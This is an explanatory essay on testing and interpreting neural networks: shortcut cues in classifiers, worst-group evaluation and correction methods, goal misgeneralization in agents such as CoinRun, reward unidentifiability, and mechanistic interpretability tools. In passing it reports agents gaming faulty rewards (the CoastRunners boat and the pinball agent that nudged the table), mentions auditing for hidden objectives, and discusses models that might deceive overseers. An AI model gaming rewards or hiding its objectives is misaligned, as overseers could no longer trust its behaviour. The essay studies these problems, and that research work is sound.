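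Defenders of explanation reply that the model's accuracy isn't all that matters. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with a model more accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer London's charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that a preference for accurate black boxes could be one too, because the benefit to patients depends on how people interpret the outputs. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, distinguishes two purposes that opacity can undermine: making sure that a model generalises and getting good decisions from doctor and machine together. Testing the model on its own addresses only the first of these.

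### Designing the tests

London asks for tests on several data sets that reflect the range of real conditions, a search for the conditions under which accuracy breaks down, trials that compare the system with existing care, and continued checks in use. Whether these tests can detect a misleading cue depends partly on where the cue comes from.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins of shortcuts, using a network that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, that cue comes from how people collected the data. A water background is a cue because waterbirds really do appear on water more often. Testing on pictures from other photographers would expose a network that relies on the signature, but is unlikely to expose one that relies on the water. Likewise, validation at a new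 hospital can expose reliance on one hospital's scanner marker, but may not expose reliance on a chest tube.

To expose a cue of the second kind, testers have to look for cases where it points to the wrong answer, such as pictures of landbirds on water. They then report results separately for each combination of answer and cue. Suppose 49% of the pictures show waterbirds on water, 49% show landbirds on land, and each of the two mismatched groups makes up 1%. A network that classifies by background alone is 98% accurate overall. Its average group accuracy, the mean of its accuracies in the four groups, is 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

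Testers can also break results down by hospital, scanner, age or sex without suspecting a particular cue, but each group must contain enough cases. If a network gets all n cases in a group right, the 95% upper limit on its error rate there is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n when n is large. With 300 cases the limit is about 1%, and with two cases it is 78%. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a random sample has to contain about 30,000 cases to include 300 from that group, so testers usually have to collect rare cases on purpose.

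A trial that compares the network with existing care can reveal effects that no test on old records would show, because the network's advice changes how doctors treat patients. Monitoring continues the testing after deployment. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and the network's error rate rises from 5% to 10%. At the old rate, staff would expect about 10 errors in 200 cases, give or take three, so 20 errors would stand out. A hospital that confirms 20 diagnoses a week needs ten weeks to collect 200 cases. If the rise is limited to a group that makes up a tenth of patients, collecting 200 cases from that group takes about two years. Monitoring can catch a shift that nobody predicted, but only after the network has made the errors, and only if someone later finds out the right answers.

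Relying on these tests means assuming that a model handles test cases the same way it handles real ones. People auditing a model for hidden objectives cannot make that assumption.

### Training for the worst group

Developers can also use the groups during training. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over all n examples:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on input xᵢ with correct answer yᵢ. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group does worst:

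min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n_g is the number of examples in group g.

In the bird example, suppose a rule based on the background has a loss of 0.05 in the two matched groups and 3 in the two mismatched ones, while a rule based on the bird has a loss of 0.2 in all four. The background rule's average loss is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.109, which is below 0.2, so ordinary training selects it. Group DRO selects the bird rule because its highest group loss is 0.2, compared with 3 for the background rule.

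Training only on the worst group at each step is unstable, as Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain. The usual algorithm therefore gives each group a weight w_g, which grows with the group's loss L_g:

w_g ← w_g · exp(ηL_g)

It rescales the weights to add up to 1, then adjusts the network to reduce Σ w_g L_g. If the four weights start at 0.25 and η is 0.1, one step with the background rule's losses raises the weights of the mismatched groups to about 0.29 and lowers the others to 0.21.

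This method can fail if a large network memorises the few mismatched training pictures. The training loss is then low in every group, but the network still relies on the background for new pictures. Developers therefore combine Group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights and stop training early. They can also give small groups more priority by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant they choose. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 pictures and 0.05 for a group of 392.

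Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This works if the network has already learned to detect the right feature but gives it too little weight. Both methods need group labels, so someone has to know the cue and record which training pictures contain it.

### Generating counterexamples

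Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, present a method that needs no group labels, called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). Suppose a network has to recognise smiling faces but relies on a watermark that tends to be bolder in the pictures of smiling people. CFKD works as follows:

1. Take a picture of a face that isn't smiling, and use an image generator to change it slightly until the network classifies it as smiling.
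2. Show the original and the altered picture to a teacher, who judges whether the person is now smiling.
3. If not, the change affected the wrong feature, for instance by making the watermark bolder. Add the altered picture to the training data with the label "not smiling".
4. Retrain the network, and repeat if necessary.

The altered picture is both an explanation of what the network responds to and a test case that separates the cue from the target. The method can work even when the original data contain no mismatched cases, whereas Group DRO would have no such cases to give more weight to.

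Developers also need a way to choose the best version of the retrained network, since ordinary validation data may contain the same misleading cue. Bender and colleagues judge each version by the share of altered pictures that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. The teacher can be a person who knows the subject, but most experiments used a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation. When a control teacher answered at random, accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more pictures.

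How well the correction works also depends on the image generator. On the tissue images described below, the network's average group accuracy was 55.3% before correction. It rose to 78.7% with the researchers' preferred generator, but was between 48.4% and 55.3% with three others.

### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on image data with known cues.

| Data set | Task | Misleading cue |
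|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Boldness of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast of each hospital's images |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

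The researchers made two versions of the first four data sets. In the symmetric version, each class has its own value of the cue in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, this holds for only one class, and the other is split evenly between the two values. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. The researchers left Follicles unchanged. Classifying its 1,507 images by size alone would be correct for 82% of them.

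Networks trained in the usual way learned the shortcuts. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network scored 99% on validation images but 55.3% on a test set with equal groups.

The researchers then applied each method to these networks. CFKD and two forms of Class Artifact Compensation, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use explanations, but DFR and Group DRO do not. P-ClArC projects the cue out of the network's activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to the cue. All the methods except CFKD received correct group labels. The table gives the average group accuracy on test data, in per cent.

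| Data | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
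| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Methods that use explanations came first in eight of the nine rows, with CFKD first in six and RR-ClArC in two. Averaged over the rows, CFKD reached 84.1%, RR-ClArC 78.9% and P-ClArC 75.2%, while the methods without explanations, Group DRO and DFR, reached 71.3% and 68.8%. By worst-group accuracy, the methods without explanations came first in two rows. On asymmetric Camelyon17, for example, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%, while CFKD lowered it to 36.2%.

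The methods that use explanations generally did better in this experiment, but the conditions favoured them. Developers normally use Group DRO to train a network from the start. Here it was used to correct networks that had already mostly memorised their rare training images, so there was little loss left to reduce. DFR works best with fresh data, which it was not given here. It came second on Follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images instead of eight. CFKD's teacher was trained on balanced data that was not available to the other methods.

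The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Bender helped to develop CFKD, and the 2025 paper shares two authors and most of its figures with the comparison, so the two don't confirm each other independently. The figures that differ show how much the results depend on the set-up. DFR, for example, scores 71.9% on symmetric Camelyon17 in the 2025 paper but 63.2% in the comparison. All the networks had the same architecture, ResNet-18, and every task had only two classes.

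The comparison supports the reliabilists in one respect, because Delzer and Bender judged every method, including those that use explanations, by testing the corrected networks on groups where the cue and the answer disagree.

### Shifts nobody thought of

Critics of testing object that people can test only for the shifts they have thought of. For example, people collect pictures of landbirds on water only if they already suspect that the background matters, and most data sets don't record cues like the background.

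Tests at new sites are a partial exception. If a network relies on a cue that nobody has suspected, its accuracy can fall at a new hospital where the cue is missing or different. The fall shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify the cause.

Explanations have a similar limit, because someone has to recognise the cue in them. Delzer and Bender repeated their comparison with group labels from SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters. The labels were usable for only five of the nine versions, and even among those, only 20% of the pictures assigned to one rare group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they sorted the heatmaps by eye, knowing which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have got the same results.

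SpRAy also found patterns that the researchers weren't looking for. It grouped the pictures of blond people by background colour instead of sex, and some of the tissue images by a black bar at the edge. These may have been further shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels for them and so could not measure their effect.

However, recognising a cue is easier than thinking of it in advance. For example, the source tag on the horse pictures was an obvious fault once a heatmap had highlighted it. Explanations can therefore reveal more cues to test, and tests can measure how much each one matters.

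Correcting a network also requires enough rare cases to tell whether the correction worked. If a rare group has only two validation images, a network can score 100% on it by luck. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC did better on the validation images when applied near the start of the network, but better on the test data when applied in the middle.

CFKD requires less of the teacher, the person who checks the network, because the teacher can say whether a face is smiling without noticing the watermark. But the teacher must be able to classify the altered pictures. When CFKD failed to improve the network on asymmetric Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender examined the altered tissue images but lacked the expertise to judge them, so they could not work out what had gone wrong.

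## Why explaining an output does not establish an objective

Most of the networks discussed so far are classifiers, which give one answer to one input. An agent that plays a game or works through a long task takes many actions, and even a faithful attribution cannot show on its own what those actions are directed at. An attribution describes how the parts of one input contributed to one output, whereas a learned objective is a pattern in what the system would do across many situations, including ones nobody has tried.

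### Two agents with the same heatmap

Suppose two agents earn a reward for reaching a coin, and the coin is the only yellow object in their training levels. One agent has learned to go to coins, and the other has learned to go to yellow objects. They take the same actions throughout training, and an accurate heatmap marks the coin for both. They behave differently only when a level contains, say, a silver coin and a yellow key.

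In a similar experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it. A heatmap that highlighted the line in a training maze would have been consistent with the agent seeking either yellow objects or diagonal lines.

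Sharper heatmaps don't solve the problem. Let f and g be the scores that two agents' networks give to moving right. If f(x′) = g(x′) for every image x′ close to a training image x, then

∇f(x) = ∇g(x)

so the agents' gradient heatmaps are identical on every training image. The agents could still act differently in a level unlike any in training. Integrated gradients and SHAP also use altered images, such as darkened ones or ones with parts removed, but they reveal a difference only if the networks disagree on those particular images.

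When two agents rely on different parts of the picture, a faithful attribution can distinguish them. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe one agent that moves right to catch a ball in the middle and another that moves right to avoid a ball on the left. They argue that the usual methods would explain both moves in the same way, because those methods look for features that preserve the action. That claim seems too strong for two separately trained networks. Deleting the left-hand ball might change only the second agent's move, and a faithful attribution would then show the difference.

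Yang and colleagues instead propose looking for the features that preserve the reward the environment gives. Their method therefore cannot reveal that an agent has learned to pursue something else that coincides with that reward.

Reading an agent's whole policy can reveal an unintended strategy when a heatmap does not. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent, controlled by a small decision tree, that had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. These two rules were enough to solve the single training layout. Anyone who read the tree could predict that the agent would fail if the goal moved, but a deep network's policy is far too large to read in this way.

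### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent trained on a reward R scores poorly on R in new conditions because it competently pursues a different reward R′. If the agent gets stuck or moves at random instead, its capabilities have failed to generalize, which is a different problem.

To make "pursues" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

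p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum averages, over possible rewards R, the probability of the path for an agent pursuing R, weighted by the reward's prior probability η(R). The second sum runs over "devices" d, which are fixed rules for responding to what is in view, without any goal. The path counts as goal-directed if the first sum is larger.

The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible goals were to reach particular squares. In the table, a lower −log p means a better explanation.

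| Path | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly identified the second path as competent pursuit of the wrong goal and the third as a failure of capability. But the researchers built these paths to match each description, so the experiment shows only that the definition can separate clear cases. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to choose.

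*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term broadly enough to include systems trained without reinforcement learning. The paper calls a goal consistent with a model's behaviour in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there. Several goals may be consistent with the model's behaviour in training. Goal misgeneralization occurs if its behaviour in a new setting is consistent with one of the unintended goals but not with the intended one. The model must also be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task well.

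One agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, it learned to follow a second player that visited them in the correct order. When researchers substituted a player that used the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative rewards, even though it could observe the rewards. Random movement would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result worse.

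Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" This behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

In all these cases the training feedback was correct, whereas the Atari pinball agent that nudged the table had a faulty reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes another faulty reward in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20% more on average than human players. Developers can discover a badly chosen reward by watching the agent exploit it in training, but goal misgeneralization may not be visible until conditions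 change. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can occur together.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

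The training levels had many layouts, but this variety didn't help because the coin was always at the end of the level. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher proportions reduced it further.

Another task, a maze game, needed much more variation. The researchers trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on the location until this region was quite large, so developers can't assume that a few exceptions in the training data will always be enough to prevent this.

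The number of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to its objective, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In a later replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that chose at random among moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

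The agent's behavior in one level is more revealing. With the coin visible behind it, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. An agent looking for the coin would have turned back. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures this more systematically by also reporting how well agents achieve the suspected wrong goal in levels where the two goals conflict. If an agent scores badly on the intended goal but well on the wrong one, incompetence is a less likely explanation.

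Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary method called ACE, which collected images from 50 new levels without reward information. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end. When a person chose the coin reward, the agent trained on it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without that choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.42%. A person had to identify the intended reward because the original training data did not determine which one it was.

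A single network can also contain more than one candidate for its objective. The CoinRun agents have two outputs, an "actor" that chooses the next move and a "critic" that estimates future reward. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference.

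They then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An accurate explanation of the critic would have led people to expect the agent to stop at the wall.

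### What attributions showed about the same game

Interpretability researchers had already studied a CoinRun agent in 2020. They used integrated gradients to divide the critic's estimate among the patterns that one hidden layer detected. Some patterns clearly corresponded to coins, enemies or buzzsaws. Coins usually raised the estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it.

The researchers checked their analysis by editing the network's weights to make it blind to particular hazards. When they removed the buzzsaw pattern, buzzsaws caused the agent to fail 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent used the pattern to avoid buzzsaws, but the researchers did no similar experiment with the coin.

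In 2021, researchers who had moved the coin in their own experiments tested the same published network on their altered levels. Like their own agents, it usually went past the coin to the end of the level, although someone looking at these attributions might have concluded that it was trying to get the coin.

This is consistent with the 2020 analysis. In ordinary levels the coin and the end wall appear together, so attributing value to the coin is compatible with either objective, an ambiguity the 2020 analysis also discusses. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could produce that rise by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. The attributions also describe the critic's estimate, which the agent doesn't use when it chooses a move.

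The 2021 researchers then applied the same attribution tools to levels with the coin in random places. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, which seemed to fit the agent's behaviour. They also found that no single pattern now detected coins independently of their surroundings.

One of the 2020 researchers replied that the comparison had changed more than the coin's position. The network had trained on the original version of the game, which shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the corner of the screen. The altered levels came from a later version without these squares. The 2021 team had also used the altered levels to select the most important patterns and calculate their contributions, so the coin pattern might have kept some influence without being selected. If its contribution did fall, the network may have detected the coin less well, or detected it but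 given it less weight. The researcher still agreed that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end.

The difference between the versions also complicates the behavioural test of the published network, but it doesn't affect the main result, because Langosco and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on the same version. They also made heatmaps for one of these agents, in which the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They concluded only that the wall appeared more important to the critic and that the coin might still matter somewhat. Comparing images with and without the coin gave a clearer answer because it measured the coin's effect directly.

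*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) notes that heatmaps suggest game-playing agents attend to the relevant parts of the screen, but that the heatmaps do not capture the reasoning behind the agents' actions.

### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, but many other objectives still fit its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all rewards under which a given way of behaving is optimal. This set always includes some useless answers, such as a reward that is always zero, which makes any behaviour optimal.

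Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which lead to the same choices.

Some differences between rewards matter in new situations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently. For instance, one reward might give 1 for the coin, 0.5 for reaching the end and 0 for falling into lava, while another gives 1 for the coin, 0 for reaching the end and 0.5 for falling into lava. If an agent can get only one of these, the coin is its best option under both rewards whenever it is within reach. When it isn't, the best option is going to the end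 under the first reward and jumping into the lava under the second.

Observing the agent in more situations can resolve this kind of ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites work in which combining data from several tasks narrowed the possible rewards.

No amount of observation can resolve a further ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe. They consider an agent as a combination of a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. Two such combinations could explain an agent that always moves right:

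1. It chooses the action with the highest reward, and moving right earns 1 while anything else earns 0.
2. It chooses the action with the lowest reward, and moving right earns −1 while anything else earns 0.

On the first description the agent gets what it wants, and on the second it always does the opposite. Both predict the same action in every possible level. The same trick works for any agent. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

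(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A third description would be that the agent moves right whatever the reward is.

People usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because reversing two signs takes very little extra code. Descriptions in which the reward plays no real part are among the simplest, while a realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is more complicated. They accept that simplicity depends on the programming language, so their result requires a reasonable choice of language. They conclude that observers need assumptions about the agent that they cannot get from its behaviour.

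An assumption about how an agent chooses actions can reveal a lot about its objective. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* offers a way to resolve the ambiguity about which objective explains an agent's behaviour. It applies to agents with entropy regularisation, which choose better actions more often, but not always. In a simple model of this kind, the probability of an action is proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value, including later rewards. If an agent moves right 88% of the time and left 12%, the two values differ by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. But if the agent systematically makes mistakes, this calculation gives the wrong values.

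Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation. Someone who knew this about a network could decide when to rely on it without determining which reward it pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with a machine that infers people's wishes in order to satisfy them, where inferring a reward with the wrong sign would be disastrous. For someone deciding whether to trust a network, the more pressing problem is that two objectives may both fit everything it has done so far but lead to different behavior once it is in use.

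### Whether a network has an objective at all

If several objectives always fit an agent's behaviour, it is unclear whether any of them belongs to the agent. One answer is that having an objective just means being disposed to act in certain ways. This view of desire is so popular in philosophy that one of its opponents calls it the "standard theory", as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a similar way, without requiring the model to represent a goal internally. Their definition draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes the intentional stance as roughly the claim that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is a goal-directed agent, and that the only question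 is how well that description works.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a way to measure how far behaviour is directed at a possible goal, such as a mouse reaching some cheese. It models how agents at every level of competence would pursue that goal, then measures how well the best-fitting one predicts the actual behaviour. A mouse that is bad at reaching the cheese can therefore still count as seeking it.

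Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence that such descriptions can be informative. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Most agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, the researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which it reached first. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices might have been erratic.

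The researchers gave each object a score s for each agent and predicted its choices with the formula

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A score difference of 1 means that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object about 73% of the time. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Each agent's preferences were therefore fairly consistent, but usually a matter of degree, unlike a single goal such as "find the red cross". Agents also still valued features of their first object after training on the second, so the latest training objective would have been an incomplete guide to their behaviour.

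In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on the yellow line chose by colour. Brown and Young also developed a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. Developers could use it to learn something about untested situations, but so far it covers only small mazes.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering about. Even when the mouse goes to the cheese, its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. Every goal has more specific versions, and researchers have to decide which to consider. In Rajcic and Søgaard's view, a measure of goal-directedness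 only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

Researchers have to choose which objectives to compare, but their choice doesn't determine the result. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the hypotheses "go to the coin" and "go right" predict different behaviour once the coin has moved, and the first prediction fails. A person can rely on that result without deciding whether the agent really wants anything, though Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain their results.

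According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), representationalist philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system has a belief or desire only if an internal state represents the content of that belief or desire and plays the right causal role. On this view, an observer who has predicted all of a network's actions so far could still be wrong about its objective, and might correct the mistake by examining the network's internal states.

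In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model that writes code. Their prompts listed several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, whose combined output indicated the next step before the model began to write it. When they copied this output from a Python task into a C++ program, the model wrote C++ code for the same step in up to 96% of cases, including partial matches, as judged by a second language model.

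The copied state caused the model to pursue a step in a different setting, so it played something like the role that representationalists require. The model had other routes, however, because it could still carry out most steps when the researchers cut these 122 heads off from the instructions. The steps came from the prompt, and the researchers propose that the model repeatedly rereads them there instead of carrying the goal forward. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model also has lasting objectives from training that researchers could find in the same way.

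## Reading a network's internal computation

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested their account of the code-writing model by copying an internal state into a different task and checking whether the expected code appeared. This method is typical of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal representations and computations. Researchers in this field look for internal variables that drive behaviour and test their findings by changing those variables.

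### The case for looking inside

The coin-seeking and yellow-seeking agents behave identically in training but may differ internally. One network might steer by a variable that tracks the coin, and the other by a variable that tracks the nearest yellow object. A researcher who found these variables could predict which agent will ignore a silver coin before building a level with one. They could also test the prediction by changing the variable in an ordinary level and watching where the agent goes.

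Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that understanding a model's internal computation matters most when the model might deceive people. Its behaviour is then unreliable evidence, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He hopes for a tool like an MRI scan that would detect a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected interpretability to achieve this within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

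This hope depends on whether networks contain variables that people can understand, and whether researchers can find enough of them. So far, the evidence for the first is much better.

### Probes

A linear probe is the simplest of the tools. Researchers record a layer's activations for inputs with and without some property, such as chest X-rays from two hospitals. They then train a small classifier to predict the property from the activations:

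p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here, a is the list of activations, and training determines the values of w and b. If a = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = 0, then w·a is 2 and the probe gives a probability of 0.88.

If a probe can predict a property of new inputs from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about that property. This evidence is only correlational, because the network may never use the information. For example, a probe on the pneumonia classifier of Zech and colleagues could show that an inner layer contains information about the hospital, but not that this information affects the diagnosis.

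### Patching, ablation and steering

To find out whether a network uses an internal state, researchers have to change it. Activation patching works as follows:

1. Run the network on one input, such as a question about Texas, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a similar input with a different answer, such as the same question about California.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones.
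4. Measure how far the output moves towards the first answer.

Let m be the network's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. If m is 4 in the first run, −2 in the second and 2.5 after patching, the patch has restored

(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75

or three quarters of the difference. This is evidence of cause, though only for the inputs tested.

Ablation removes a state by setting it to zero or to its average. If the output changes, the network was using that state. An unchanged output doesn't prove the state was unused, because another part of the network may have done the same job. The code-writing model, for example, still carried out most steps without the 122 attention heads.

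Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations:

a ← a + αv

The direction is often the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, and α sets the strength. Amodei describes a version of Claude in which researchers strengthened the representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but strong steering may cause it in a way that never occurs when the network runs normally.

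### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods require researchers to know where to look. According to Amodei, Anthropic found that some individual units in language models represented a recognisable concept, but most responded to an incoherent mixture of concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

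Sparse autoencoders, which De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts in image networks, try to undo this mixing. An encoder turns the activations a into a long list of unit strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = max(0, W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero.

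Suppose a = (3, 4) and the decoder has units for three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild a exactly from the first two units with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so using the third unit alone gives the lower loss. Lowering its strength to 4.95 reduces the total loss to 0.4975, so the method allows some reconstruction error to get smaller strengths. The loss doesn't depend on how later layers use the activations, so an autoencoder can find a low-loss description that doesn't match the variables the network uses.

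As with the image networks, researchers name these units, usually called features, after the inputs that activate them. A name is therefore based only on correlation until someone ablates the unit or steers the model with it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

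### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features affect one another on a single prompt. Researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of sparse units. They then calculate each active feature's contribution to later ones by multiplying its activation by its effect per unit of activation. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and raises an "Austin" feature by 1.5 per unit, it contributes 3. The researchers drop the weak links and read the rest as a diagram of the computation. Anything the substitute fails to reproduce remains as unexplained error.

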